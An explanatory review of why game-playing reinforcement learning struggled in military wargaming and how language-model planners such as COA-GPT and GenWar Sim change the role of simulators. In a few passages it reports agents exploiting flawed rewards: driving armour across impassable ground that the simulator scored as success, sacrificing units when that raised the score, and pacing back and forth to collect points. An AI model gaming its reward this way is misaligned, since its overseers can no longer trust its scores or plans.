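# Which obstacles to military game-playing AI do language models avoid, and which remain?

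## What kept game-playing AI out of military planning before 2022?

A wargame is a game of conflict in which people or programs make decisions and see the consequences. Armed forces use wargames to train officers, try out plans and compare equipment before buying it. Some wargames are played on paper maps with dice and an umpire. In others, a computer program called a simulator works out what happens when forces meet. During planning, a staff draws up several courses of action, which are candidate plans that assign tasks to forces to achieve a mission. It then tests each one in a wargame against a likely enemy response before the commander chooses.

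Between 2015 and 2019, programs learned to play Atari video games, Go and StarCraft II at least as well as strong human players. StarCraft II, in which each player runs an economy and commands up to hundreds of units in real time, looked enough like a battle to interest armies. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) wanted to know whether the same methods could make its wargames quicker, cheaper or better. Goodman, Risi and Lucas (2020) answered in *AI and Wargaming* with a set of usable techniques and a long list of conditions for using them. Researchers working for the US Army and Air Force soon ran into many of the same conditions.

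A few years later, researchers began studying language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, for military planning. These models seem to need much less of what game-playing AI lacked. Judging whether they do requires knowing how each kind of system learns.

### How a game-playing agent learns

The basic method is reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. At each step *t*, the agent receives a description of the situation, the state *s*ₜ. It picks an action *a*ₜ from its policy, π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ), which gives the probability of each action in that state. The game then moves to a new state and returns a reward, *r*ₜ₊₁. Training adjusts the policy to increase the sum of these rewards.

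An early version of the method, Q-learning, uses a table with one entry, *Q*(*s*, *a*), for the value of each action in each state. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ states, far too many for such a table to exist. In 2015 DeepMind replaced the table with a neural network, which estimates the value of actions in new states based on their similarity to states in its training data. Most of the later successes build on this idea.

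A reward function is the formula that turns an outcome into a number, and somebody has to write it. In chess this is easy, since the only reward is the result at the end. In longer games, a reward that comes only at the end gives the agent little to learn from. For Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five, OpenAI relied on people who knew the game to design extra rewards for things like gathering resources.

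The agent also needs an opponent. In self-play it trains against copies of itself, so the opposition improves as fast as it does. OpenAI's agent played 80 per cent of its training games against its current self and 20 per cent against older versions. Playing older versions guards against a known problem in which two players keep countering each other's latest strategy without either getting better. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent whose opponent favours rock learns paper, the opponent learns scissors, the agent learns rock, and the cycle can repeat forever.

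Some agents look ahead before they move. To do this, they need a forward model, a copy of the game that they can run to see where a move leads. The best-known way of using one is Monte Carlo tree search. For each decision, it tries many lines of play on the copy and records how often it has tried each move and the average result. It uses these records to split the remaining tries between moves that have done well and moves it has hardly explored. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, combined search with learning. It trained a network on games it had played using search, then used the improved network to guide the next round of search, and its play kept improving.

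Training these systems requires a huge number of games. Each agent in the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, went through up to 200 years of play in 14 days. Goodman and colleagues roughly estimate that a single AlphaZero training run cost more than $250,000, and that the StarCraft II work cost several million dollars including the development team's salaries. In their calculation for MuZero, a related DeepMind system, most of the money went on playing games, which used 1,000 of Google's specialised chips, while learning used 16.

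A defence ministry can afford to spend $250,000 once, and costs were already falling (AlphaZero needed an eighth of the computing of its predecessor), but the ministry would have to pay for training again for each new scenario. A Go program trains for one game whose rules don't change, whereas a military planner faces a new map, a new enemy and new equipment each time.

### How a language model learns

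A language model starts from text. During its first training it reads a passage up to some point and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to the next fragment of a word). Training then adjusts the network to make the word that really came next more probable. For a passage of words *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, the quantity that training reduces is

−Σ log *p*(*w*ₜ | *w*₁ … *w*ₜ₋₁),

which is large when the model gave the true continuation a low probability. Nobody has to write a reward function for the subject matter, and no simulator runs. Whatever the model picks up about rivers, artillery or supply, it picks up because such knowledge helps to predict sentences about them.

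Developers then train the model on examples of instructions paired with good responses, and usually also on people's judgments of its answers or on tasks with checkable results. This stage often uses reinforcement learning, so language models and game-playing systems overlap more than the contrast between text and games suggests.

Finally, language models can learn in context. A user can put doctrine, a map description or a few worked examples before the question, and the model adapts its answer to them without retraining. When the mission changes, a game-playing agent usually needs more training, while a language model may need only a different paragraph in the prompt, though its answer may still be poor.

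Language models were marginal to military game-playing AI in 2020. Goodman and colleagues mentioned them in only one sentence, in a passage on how agents might learn new tasks faster, and did not propose them as planners. The sentence described how a network could train on all of Wikipedia and then specialise in parliamentary speeches or medical journals.

### Where wargames differ from Go and StarCraft II

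To find out how far the successes in games would carry, Goodman and colleagues compared wargames with six families of game and test environment, feature by feature, on fourteen features. Their wargames included two commercial titles realistic enough for some defence use: Command: Modern Air and Naval Operations (CMANO) and Flashpoint Campaigns, which covers land combat. StarCraft II and Dota 2 came out closest to wargames overall, and a simulator for robot limbs came out furthest away. Some of the features look like this:

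| Feature | Go | StarCraft II | CMANO and Flashpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible actions at one move | At most 361 | 10⁸ or more | 10¹⁰ or more |
| Hidden information | None | Fog of war | Fog of war |
| Chance | None | Random damage | Random damage and random spotting of enemies |
| Starting position | Always the same | Varies by map | Varies by scenario |
| The two sides | Alike | Different units, same goal | Different units, positions and goals |
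| Result | Win or lose | Win or lose | A scale of victory points |

The numbers in the first row come from multiplying the options of each unit, so even ten units with ten possible orders each have 10¹⁰ combined moves. Researchers at the time reduced such spaces by letting the agent choose among ready-made scripts, such as "take cover" or "seek high ground". This speeds up learning by orders of magnitude but makes the agent less flexible, since it can do only what somebody has scripted.

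How much this matters depends on the agent's level of command. In CMANO, a player may make 100,000 decisions in a game. In Flashpoint, the player enters orders at a few set moments and then watches 15 to 30 minutes of simulated time pass, which is closer to what a headquarters does.

Variation between scenarios was a bigger obstacle than it might seem. A Go program can safely overfit to its board, learning that one setting and nothing more general, because the board never changes, but a wargame agent that has learned only one map is useless on the next. Goodman and colleagues judged deep reinforcement learning (the kind that uses large neural networks) unsuitable for completely unseen scenarios. They also expected changing objectives to remain a research problem for some time. A force ordered to seize a bridge may get new orders to fall back and reinforce elsewhere, and an agent trained on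 the first goal has learned nothing about the second.

Self-play also works less well in military planning, because it relies on the two sides being similar. A policy that Blue learns for its own tanks and goals is a poor model of a Red force with different tanks and goals.

Another obstacle was fog of war, the part of the situation hidden from a player. Reasoning about it with full rigour would require an agent to track every state the hidden part might be in, which is feasible only in toy problems. AlphaStar and the Dota 2 agent still coped with fog of war, but computer games show the player everything that any friendly unit sees. A real commander relies on units' reports, and a company under fire reports little more than that fact and a guess at the enemy's strength. None of the games in the comparison, including CMANO and Flashpoint, limited the player to such reports.

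### The missing simulator

A fast, copyable forward model is one of the things Goodman and colleagues stressed most, but it is not among their fourteen features because it is not strictly part of the game. Every computer game contains some sort of forward model, or it could not run. For search, the software must also let the agent copy the whole position mid-game, try a move on the copy and discard it, repeatedly, without changing the live game. Adding this to an existing program is fiddly and introduces bugs.

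Reinforcement learning can work without copying the simulator. OpenAI's Dota 2 games could run only from start to finish, at about half normal speed, and the company compensated with ten months of training on a vast number of processors. But an agent without search is less adaptable. In competitions on two simpler research platforms, the organisers tested programs on unfamiliar maps. The winners relied on planning and search, with little direct reinforcement learning, even though they had only 40 to 100 milliseconds to choose a move. Developers therefore could not use the methods that coped best with new scenarios in a wargame whose simulator nobody could copy.

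The US Army Research Laboratory met the problem in practice. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021), in *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, set out to train an "artificial commander" and looked for a simulator with at least these five features:

- an interface through which a learning program can read the state of the battle and send orders;
- a speed faster than real time;
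- the ability to run many battles in parallel, ideally across several machines;
- random variation of conditions during training, so that the agent learns something general;
- realistic combat, including terrain, visibility, communications, weapon ranges and damage.

They found none that had all five out of the box, so they adapted two that fell short in different ways.

StarCraft II had an interface for learning programs but wasn't realistic, so one team rebuilt it around TigerClaw, a scenario in which a Blue brigade crosses a dry river valley, defeats a Red force and captures specific terrain. TigerClaw was later used to test COA-GPT, a planner built on a language model. The team gave the game's science-fiction units military map symbols and new ranges and speeds, with a "Siege Tank" representing armour and a "Banshee" representing aviation. They estimated damage and endurance, choosing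 values that would give both sides a hard fight. OpSim, a military decision-support tool, was realistic but not designed for AI, so the team had to add an interface for learning programs.

Training was still slow. The StarCraft II version ran 12,800 battles, or 8 million training steps, a day on 35 processors, and the agents needed over 40 million steps to reach satisfactory results. Each attempt therefore took at least five days, and tuning a reward function takes many attempts.

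The agents did learn. Compared with a commander that followed rules written by military experts, the trained commander in OpSim cut average Blue losses from about 4 units to 0.4 and raised Red losses from 5.4 to 8.4. In StarCraft II, the agent scored slightly better than a human player, but that comparison rests on ten battles. The team also trained and tested the agents on the same scenario, so overfitting would not show in the results. Goecks and colleagues call it an open question how much variety the training needs.

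They also report two failures that more speed would not fix. An early agent found a flaw in the simulator and drove armoured vehicles across impassable ground. The simulator counted this as a success, and the team discovered the flaw only when they examined the agent's behaviour closely. Some agents also sacrificed units whenever doing so raised the final score. The StarCraft II reward added 10 points for each enemy unit destroyed and subtracted 10 for each friendly unit lost, so an even exchange left the score unchanged.

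The OpSim agent also shows how limited such an agent's inputs and outputs were. It received 17 items of information, such as fuel consumed and distance to the goal, and chose one of 12 actions, such as "move left" or "call for fire". That format could not express an order like "delay the enemy but keep the bridge usable".

### How command tasks differ from games

The most systematic comparison of games with military command tasks was a study for the US Air Force by RAND, a US policy research institute, titled *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* (Walsh, Menthe and colleagues, 2021). It rated ten games and test environments and ten command tasks on ten characteristics that make a problem hard, scoring each characteristic from 0 (absent) to 4. The command tasks ranged from planning a day's air attacks to retargeting nuclear weapons. On average,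 30 per cent of the characteristics were present in the games, compared with 93 per cent in the command tasks.

Those averages somewhat exaggerate the difference, because the games include tic-tac-toe, Tetris and balancing a pole on a cart. StarCraft II has five of the ten characteristics and bridge has six. The two groups still do not overlap, since the command task with the fewest, finding and identifying isolated personnel, has eight. The ratings are judgments, which the team based on documents and experience for the games and on interviews with serving officers for the tasks. The finding that command tasks have more of the characteristics is therefore more reliable than the size of the difference.

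Games and command tasks differ little in complexity. A cruise missile flies through continuous space with many degrees of freedom, but its planner only has to set waypoints. They differ much more in how much data is available. Shortage of data has the highest average rating of any characteristic among the command tasks (2.9 out of 4, against 0.2 for the games). A game is its own simulator, so it can produce as much training data as a developer can pay for. Personnel recovery has no simulator and only dozens of past cases. The Army's standard planning procedure produces documents in no fixed format, and nobody routinely keeps them.

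AlphaStar reached its top level only after first learning from hundreds of thousands of games played by human experts. An article in War on the Rocks about a Marine Corps University gaming platform complained that even when records of military exercises exist, nobody has prepared them for machine learning.

Unclear goals scored low on average (1.1). Some command tasks come with a ranked list of targets, which is close to a reward function. The rating rises to 3 for the Army's intelligence preparation of the battlefield, where success is much harder to define. Risk to life and equipment scored 2.8, and it affects how much explanation a commander can demand. Goodman and colleagues thought explainability "desirable rather than essential", and pointed to tools that show which inputs most affect a network's choice. Walsh and colleagues held that military problems need stronger assurances than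 commercial ones because of what is at stake. The two positions fit different uses. An analyst who runs a thousand simulated battles to compare two rifles can accept an opaque player, but a commander about to send people across a river has more reason to want its choices explained.

Reinforcement learning still faced these obstacles after 2022. Black and Darken (2024), at the US Naval Postgraduate School, cited the fixed rules and defined parameters of competitive games as one reason success in them transfers poorly, and called for further research on scaling reinforcement learning to wargames.

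### When nobody can say who won

The difficulty so far has been reaching a good score, but when governments decide on war and escalation, there is no reliable score to reach. Davis (1988), in *Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Gaming and Simulation*, described a large program of rules and simulation for strategic analysis and noted that the subject had no body of acknowledged experts and no experimental data. A chess program's moves can be tested by the result of the game, but there is no such test for a judgment about how a rival government would respond to a blockade, and a simulator's answer only reflects its designers' assumptions. Lower levels have a milder form of the problem. Walsh and colleagues note that models of physics are more mature than models of how an adversary behaves, and in games without a computer the result may depend on an umpire's opinion.

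In *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling*, Davis and Bracken (2022) discuss conflicts with states that have nuclear weapons. They argue that AI should help players and the agents in simulations understand how an adversary with uncertain information and mistaken impressions might see the situation. It should also allow for both escalation to a catastrophe with no winner and outcomes with meaningful winners and losers.

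Goodman and colleagues considered elaborate modelling of the opponent's mind unnecessary in a two-sided wargame where one side's gain is mostly the other's loss, and useful mainly where both sides have some reason to cooperate. Treating one side's gain as the other's loss is fair for a tank battle, but two nuclear powers share an interest in avoiding the worst outcome, so modelling the opponent is normally useful at their level. An agent that has only played against itself has no experience of an enemy who misreads the situation in ways that it does not.

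### Seven obstacles and three verdicts

Together these studies identify seven obstacles. The middle column lists what each required of a reinforcement-learning agent or its developers, and the last column lists what was available in military planning.

| Obstacle | What reinforcement learning demanded | What military planning had |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Millions of steps in a fast program under the agent's control, and a copyable one for search | No simulator with all five features on the Army laboratory's list |
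| Data | Records of expert play, or enough self-play to replace them | Dozens of cases for some tasks, and exercise records unfit for training |
| Action space | A fixed set of actions, small enough to explore | Simultaneous orders to many units, with 10¹⁰ combinations or more |
| Explanation | Separate tools to trace which inputs drove a choice | Decisions that put lives at risk, and commanders who must answer for them |
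| Unverifiable judgment | A trustworthy score for every outcome | Estimated combat effects and, at the strategic level, no agreed experts or experiments |
| Deception | Training opponents that hide and mislead as a real enemy would | Partial reports, deliberate concealment and an enemy unlike oneself |
| Objectives | One reward function, written before training starts | Commander's intent, a short statement in words of purpose and desired end state, which can change mid-operation |

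Replacing the reinforcement-learning agent with a language model can affect the obstacle in each row in one of three ways. The obstacle is *avoided* if it no longer arises at any stage from the model's initial training to the use of its plan. It has *moved* if it no longer arises at one stage but now arises at another. For instance, a model might learn without a simulator, but the staff might still need one to test what the model wrote. The obstacle *persists* if it arises as before, even if the model's fluent output makes it harder to notice.

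## Does a language model still need a simulator?

Developers of game-playing agents use a simulator to train the agent, to let it search ahead on a copy of the simulator during play, and to test how well the finished agent performs. In Go or StarCraft II, one program does all three jobs, so there is little reason to separate them. Separating them is useful in military planning, because a staff could get a plan from a system that has never fought a simulated battle and still want to simulate that plan before anyone acts on it.

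The claim that language models avoid the simulator problem mostly concerns training. Its best-known support is an experiment by the US Army Research Laboratory, which had earlier struggled to find a simulator for its reinforcement-learning commander.

### Plans without training battles

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) used two OpenAI models of the GPT-4 generation, one for text and one that could also read a map image, and retrained neither. It put all the information specific to the job in a long prompt.

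The prompt assigns the model the role of a commander's assistant who develops courses of action. It includes excerpts from doctrine on six forms of manoeuvre, such as envelopment and frontal attack, and on offensive tasks such as pursuit and defensive tasks such as area defence. The mission, stated in one sentence, is to cross the river from west to east by several bridges, destroy all hostile forces and seize an objective called Lion East. A short terrain section names four bridges and gives their coordinates. The prompt also lists every unit as a structured record with an identification number, a type such as "Armor", a side and a position. The test had 16 friendly and 17 enemy units, and the model received the exact position of each.

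The model returns several courses of action in a similar structured format. Each has a name, an overview that explains why the plan is feasible and worth its risks, and one order for every friendly unit. Each order is either to move to a point and fight whatever the unit meets on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit. Software converts these orders into StarCraft II commands.

A commander sees the plan as arrows on a map and can ask for changes in plain language. For the experiment, Goecks and Waytowich fixed two such requests in advance. The first was to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation unit. The second was to send only the scout to one of the bridges and split the other ground units into two groups to attack the two enemy artillery units. After a person approves the plan, the software runs it several times in the simulator and reports the score and casualties.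 Every unit keeps its opening order throughout the battle.

Goecks and Waytowich tested the system in TigerClaw, the valley-crossing scenario that the laboratory had already built in StarCraft II. For each version, they generated five plans and ran each one ten times. They compared the results with those of a human expert, who played 15 games with a mouse and keyboard, and with those of reinforcement-learning agents from an earlier paper. The score rewarded crossing the bridges and destroying enemy units, and penalised retreats and losses.

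With text input and no human requests, COA-GPT scored higher on average than every reinforcement-learning agent. The version that also read a map image matched them before the human requests and outscored them afterwards. The best version scored 3.4 per cent below the human expert's mean. COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the reinforcement-learning agents or the human, but destroyed about as many enemy units as the other agents. Goecks and Waytowich suspect its losses were higher because it gave only one set of orders, at the start, while all the other players could react throughout the battle.

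COA-GPT wrote its plans in seconds, while the best earlier agent had trained for 112,000 simulated battles, or 70 million time steps, on 35 parallel processes. That much training would take nearly nine days at the speed the laboratory had earlier reported for this scenario.

### How far the comparison goes

That contrast leaves out the training of GPT-4, which surely took far more computing than nine days on 35 processors. But OpenAI paid for that training once and spread the cost over all the model's uses, and nobody had to build a land combat simulator for it. The experiment is convincing evidence that a language model can write a usable plan with no practice in the scenario, though the score is weaker evidence of how good the plans are.

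Each average covers 50 battles, but these come from only five plans, each run ten times. Runs of the same plan tend to come out alike because StarCraft II is mostly deterministic and chance enters TigerClaw mainly through the speed of weapons. Goecks and Waytowich attribute the spread in the results to differences between plans. The 50 battles are therefore closer to five independent observations than to 50.

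The figure of 3.4 per cent also belongs to a version that had received human help. The two requests that it was given contain much of the tactics, including which units should target the artillery and which bridge needs only a scout. The version without requests is the better test of the model alone, and its lead over the reinforcement-learning agents is the more interesting result.

The enemy was also easy to plan against. Its ground units drove to fixed positions at three crossings and fired on anything that came within range, while its aviation flew a fixed patrol. Orders given once at the start suit such an enemy because nothing it does makes them out of date. A defender who moved the artillery in response to the attack would have exposed the weakness of a plan that nobody could revise. Goecks and Waytowich list a more realistic enemy commander, other terrain and other forces as future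 work.

The lack of tests on other terrain matters most for the comparison with reinforcement learning. COA-GPT's design allows a new map without retraining, since the map and unit list are text, but the experiment used only one map. The reinforcement-learning agents had the advantage of training on that map, but they used a method from 2016, so a newer method might have provided a stronger baseline.

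From 17 to 29 July 2026, soldiers tried COA-GPT outside the laboratory, at Fort Irwin, California, during Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large Army experiment. An Army Research Laboratory announcement from the time of the exercise, *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), describes an interface for drawing a commander's intentions on a shared map and a design that lets researchers swap components. It gives no scores or casualty figures and doesn't name the language model. The 2024 results may therefore come from a system quite different from the one at Fort Irwin, and models have improved a great deal since GPT-4.

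Sun, Yu and colleagues (2023) at Nanjing University made a similar claim in *Self Generated Wargame AI*, shortly before COA-GPT appeared. Their setting is a tank battle on a map of hexagons, which a side wins by reaching a central control point first or by destroying its opponent. GPT-4 acts as the headquarters and assigns a task to each tank. A GPT-3.5 agent for each tank then comments on its task, and GPT-4 replans until no agent asks for a change. In one published exchange, GPT-4 orders a tank to hide, and the tank's agent recommends advancing instead because hiding would take the tank further from the control point.

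With no training in the game, this system won more often than four reinforcement-learning agents. Its win rate rose again when the team added a document of expert advice to the prompt. The separate scores for reaching the goal, destroying enemy units and surviving give a more mixed picture:

| Player | Goal | Kill | Survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models with expert advice | 10,504 | 298 | 4,238 |
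| Language models without it | 9,106 | 332 | 5,102 |
| Best reinforcement-learning agent by goal score | 9,102 | 745 | 4,985 |

Without the advice, the language models only tied with the best other agent on reaching the goal. The advice put them ahead, but their survival score fell below every other player's. They seem to have driven straight for the control point and accepted the losses, which is a sound way to win under these rules but possibly a poor way to command tanks. Sun and colleagues also claim that language models generalise better, but they kept the scenario and opponent fixed. Their evidence is that one system did well on different tasks without retraining, which doesn't show that it would do well on new maps.

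Neither experiment would matter much if reinforcement learning had become fast enough to train an agent for each mission. Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*, tested this at West Point, the US Army's military academy. His system takes the friendly and enemy positions that a squad leader has marked in an Army map application and rebuilds the situation in a combat simulator, where a reinforcement-learning agent practises the mission. Corbett gave the agent six hours to train, roughly the time a small unit has to plan, on a computer that costs $4,000 to $5,000. The mission was to destroy an enemy squad in a digital copy of Razish, a mock village at Fort Irwin, with about ten soldiers on each side and no vehicles or artillery.

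Five training runs took between 2.6 and 3.8 hours each with the simulator at 50 times normal speed. All stayed within the limit, but none produced a successful plan, and four recorded no enemy kills. Corbett thinks the agents settled too early on routes that scored fairly well. The reward function may have contributed, because an agent earned 0.002 points for a step towards the enemy and lost only 0.0008 for a step away. It could therefore gain points by pacing back and forth without firing. Corbett concludes that reinforcement learning alone is unlikely to suit small units in the field. He proposes starting the training from the squad leader's own plan, but has not yet tested this.

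So training time was still an obstacle for game-playing methods in 2026. A planner like COA-GPT avoids it, partly because it doesn't control the units directly. It gives orders of the form "go there and fight", and StarCraft II's own code steers the units, aims and fires. Corbett's agent, by contrast, had to discover how to cross a village. Like COA-GPT, a real headquarters can leave such skills to others, because trained soldiers carry out its orders. But anyone who wants the machine to control the units as well has to find a way to give it those skills.

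### Language models that do train in games

Language models no longer learn only from text, which also weakens the contrast with systems that learn in simulators. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, 2025) surveys the use of reinforcement learning at every stage of a language model's training, focusing most on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, the model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The program might compare a mathematical answer with the known one or run tests on code.

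A checking program of this kind serves the same purpose as the score in a game. Current language models have therefore had a lot of practice by trial and error, much of it in subjects where checks are quick and nearly always right. Combat has no such check, because a simulated battle takes longer to run than a test on a few lines of code, and the simulator can reward mistakes. The Army laboratory's early agent, for example, was rewarded for driving armoured vehicles across impassable ground.

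Several groups have trained language models by self-play. In *SPIRAL* (2025), a model plays two-player text games against copies of itself and is rewarded according to the result. Its reasoning also improved on tasks outside the games. Training against a fixed opponent failed, while self-play kept producing gains, which matches the experience with game-playing agents. *Stratagem* (2026) warns that a model rewarded only for winning may learn tricks specific to one game, such as the fact that a king beats a queen. It therefore gives more weight to games in which the model's reasoning looks general. A small model trained this way on three text games made some of its largest gains in competition mathematics. These gains are good evidence of transfer but provide little evidence about tactical skill.

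Self-play has also brought back familiar problems. *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) trains models on one cooperative task and one competitive task. Updating the model during play was inefficient because the reward came only at the end of a long exchange, so the researchers recorded the games first and trained on the recordings.

None of these three projects used a combat simulator. A developer who wanted to train a language model in one would need most of what the Army laboratory had looked for in 2021. Running the model would also add to the training time. In one StarCraft II experiment, a small language model took about two seconds for each decision. At that rate, 70 million decisions would take more than four years on a single machine. A language model would make far fewer decisions in each battle, because its orders are broader, and developers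 can run many copies at once, but the slow pace helps explain why they have started with card games and puzzles. *Orak* (2025) provides a common set of video games, including StarCraft II, for training and testing agents built on language models. However, *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) still describes structured learning from an agent's own games as a gap in work on high-level StarCraft II strategy.

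Another approach gives the two kinds of system different jobs. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026), a language model selects a strategy during the game, and a reinforcement-learning agent carries it out. The agent trains in the game beforehand. Each training episode uses a randomly chosen strategy, which comes with its own extra reward of the form

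*F*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Φ gives every state a value under the current strategy, *s* and *s*′ are the states before and after the action, and γ is a number, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The agent receives only the change in Φ, so it loses whatever it gained by moving towards the enemy if it moves back. Moving back and forth, which would have been rewarded in Corbett's simulation, therefore earns nothing. The language model needs no combat training, but the agent that carries out its choices needs full combat training and therefore still needs a simulator. The paper also leaves open whether a model small enough to run on a local machine can reason well about space.

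### Searching ahead

COA-GPT writes a plan without trying any moves on a copy of the game. It therefore needs no forward model, but it also lacks the search that made AlphaZero strong. In principle, a language model could act as its own forward model by predicting in words what an order would lead to. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about battles and StarCraft II, so the idea is plausible.

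In *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well a language model could predict what a player would see five seconds later, given everything the player could see now and the player's next orders. They compared the predictions with an unchanged copy of what the player could see now. They first tested two sizes of Qwen3, an openly available language model, without StarCraft II training, and then trained the smaller one for the task.

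| Prediction error (lower is better) | Copy of the present | Larger model, no StarCraft II training | Smaller model, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerals in stock | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Progress of work under way, in percentage points | 24.8 | 24.3 | 0.4 |
| Positions of own forces | 8.4 | 9.8 | 3.5 |
| Positions of enemy forces | 16.1 | 17.8 | 18.1 |

Training on general text gave the larger model almost no advantage over the copy, and the larger model did worse on positions. The trained model was much better at predicting its own side, but it learned from 50,407 examples that the team had recorded by running a scripted player in StarCraft II, so the forward model still depended on a simulator. Every model, including the trained one, failed to predict enemy positions, because a single partial view doesn't determine what a hidden opponent will do next. Qwen3 is a modest model by 2026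 standards, so the most capable systems might forecast better.

Zhang and colleagues then used the forecasts in play. A language model proposes an action, the trained model predicts the result, and the first model keeps or revises its proposal. With the larger Qwen3 making the decisions, the win rate against three levels of the game's built-in opponent rose from 20 to 50 per cent, from 25 to 40 per cent and from 20 to 50 per cent. Each figure comes from only 20 games.

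They also added the parts one at a time, using the smaller model against the hardest of the three opponents. Alone, the model won none of its 20 games. It won one when it reviewed its own proposals, two when it also had forecasts from an untrained model, and four with the trained forecasts. Wins rose with each addition, as expected, but the differences are too small to tell neighbouring versions apart. The clearest improvement came from the review alone, which raised the share of valid actions from 25 to 78 per cent. Some of the benefit of reviewing a plan therefore comes from correcting invalid actions, which doesn't require a forward model.

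This kind of search is shallow because it examines one action over five seconds, whereas Monte Carlo tree search compares many lines of play. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the forecast to ten seconds, it became less accurate, though it still beat the copy on most measures of the player's own side. An Army plan covers hours or days. The forecasts also raised the time per decision from 2 seconds to nearly 12, and the game was paused while the models worked. *Orak* pauses StarCraft II in the same way. A 12-second wait is acceptable for a staff with an afternoon to plan, but a unit under fire can't pause the battle while it waits for a decision.

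A planner built on a language model can skip looking ahead and accept weaker plans, as COA-GPT does. To look ahead with any accuracy, it still needs a simulator, either beforehand to produce training examples or during planning to test each idea.

### Letting a simulator decide the outcome

The third job of a simulator is to check a finished plan, and language models have changed this job least. Goecks and Waytowich relied on StarCraft II to evaluate COA-GPT. Without the simulated battles, they could not have discovered that its plans, despite their persuasive overviews, lost more friendly units than the alternatives. Their procedure also runs the simulation after the commander has approved a plan, whereas Army planners wargame early enough for the results to change the choice.

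The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a research centre that works for the US government, has built GenWar Sim around this division of labour. The system connects a language model to the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling (AFSIM), a combat simulator widely used across US defence. The language model handles the conversation, and AFSIM computes what happens.

Before GenWar Sim, a human analyst wrote down how each ship, aircraft or missile battery should behave, coded those instructions into AFSIM and studied the output. According to Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools*, setting up a scenario often takes a team of specialists a month or more. Kelly Diaz, who manages the GenWar programme, said she had taken a week of AFSIM training and still couldn't do anything with it. In GenWar Sim, a player describes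 a move in plain English, and the language model turns it into AFSIM inputs within minutes.

The first trial gave the language model a larger role. Johns Hopkins APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* describes a hypothetical conflict with two friendly players and one enemy, any of whom could be a person or a language model. The model took the analyst's place in a loop, proposing moves and receiving AFSIM's results. The team had a new scenario running in less than two weeks. APL also plans to have AI players in GenWar Sim propose and test their own moves. This would be a form of search that uses a real simulator as the forward model instead of the language model's own forecasts.

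GenWar Sim restores physical limits. An aircraft in AFSIM can't fly further than its fuel allows, even if a language model has written that it does. The simulator also rejects inputs that make no sense, such as landing 16 aircraft on the moon, an example given by Andrew Mara, who leads national security analysis at APL. GenWar Sim restores repeatability as well. Given the same inputs and the same random numbers, a simulator should produce the same battle, so an analyst can change one missile's range, run the battle again and attribute any difference to that change. If a language model adjudicated the moves, a change in its wording could also alter the result.

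APL's other wargaming system suggests what can happen without a simulator. SAGE, the Strategic AI Gaming Engine, uses language models in place of human players in policy discussions, and can also use them as the umpire. James Miller, an assistant director at APL, told a conference that the version with no humans "loves to go off the rails". He still saw value in it, because a user can run hundreds of games in days and look for patterns or surprising ideas. A bad game does little harm when used that way, but it would do more if a commander relied on it to choose between two plans.

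The safeguard in GenWar Sim catches only some translation errors. AFSIM can reject an impossible order, but it can't detect a possible order that the player didn't mean. Suppose a player wants a ship to hold its position until the convoy has passed, and the language model writes an instruction to hold for six hours. AFSIM will accept the instruction and accurately simulate an order the player didn't intend. A human analyst can make the same mistake, but the analyst knows AFSIM and might notice it in the code, while GenWar Sim is meant for people who can't read the code. Breaking Defense reports no error rate for the translations, and neither does APL in its accounts of the system.

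### What comes back with the simulator

Using a simulator for adjudication means waiting for it to run. The US Naval War College met this problem in Global 21, a wargame for the Pacific Fleet with more than 700 participants and nine 20-hour days of play. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* (Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk) describes how the college used a set of detailed simulation tools there, for the first time in a major game. The tools helped determine which ships each side could find and track, but covered only some of the ships in the game.

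In the college's usual format, players write orders, experts decide the results of combat, and the game moves to the next turn. Detailed simulation suits this format poorly because it requires almost continuous adjudication. Together, the simulation and the AI analysis tools also needed much more computing power, more staff, more technical experts and more space. Compton and colleagues conclude that an organisation has to rethink how it designs and staffs a wargame before it adds such tools. A language model that cuts scenario set-up from a month to minutes does not remove most of these demands, because the simulator still has to run and people still have to interpret the results.

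The armed forces still seem willing to pay for simulators. The Air Force introduced a platform called WarMatrix at a two-week wargame that ended on 27 March 2026. Jamison (2026) reports in *Air Force Completes GE 26 Wargame, Debuts WarMatrix Platform* that AI sped up the analysis, while physics-based models informed the adjudication. The Army's requirements for its next command system include a built-in simulation tool, and Corbett cites those requirements as a reason for his project. Neither service would have much reason to put new simulators at the centre of its plans if language models had removed the need for them.

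Language models may at least make simulators easier to build. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) mentions an earlier method in which a language model writes structured scenarios, guided by a database of military entities and their relations. In *What Happened When I Ran My Sustainment Wargame 1,000 Times?* (2026), Chretien, a retired Army officer who specialised in modelling and simulation, describes using AI-assisted coding to run his own wargame about military supply as a computer simulation. His example suggests that one expert with a language model can now do work that used to need a programming team. Running the game a thousand times shows how much the outcome varies under its rules, but not whether those rules describe a real supply line.

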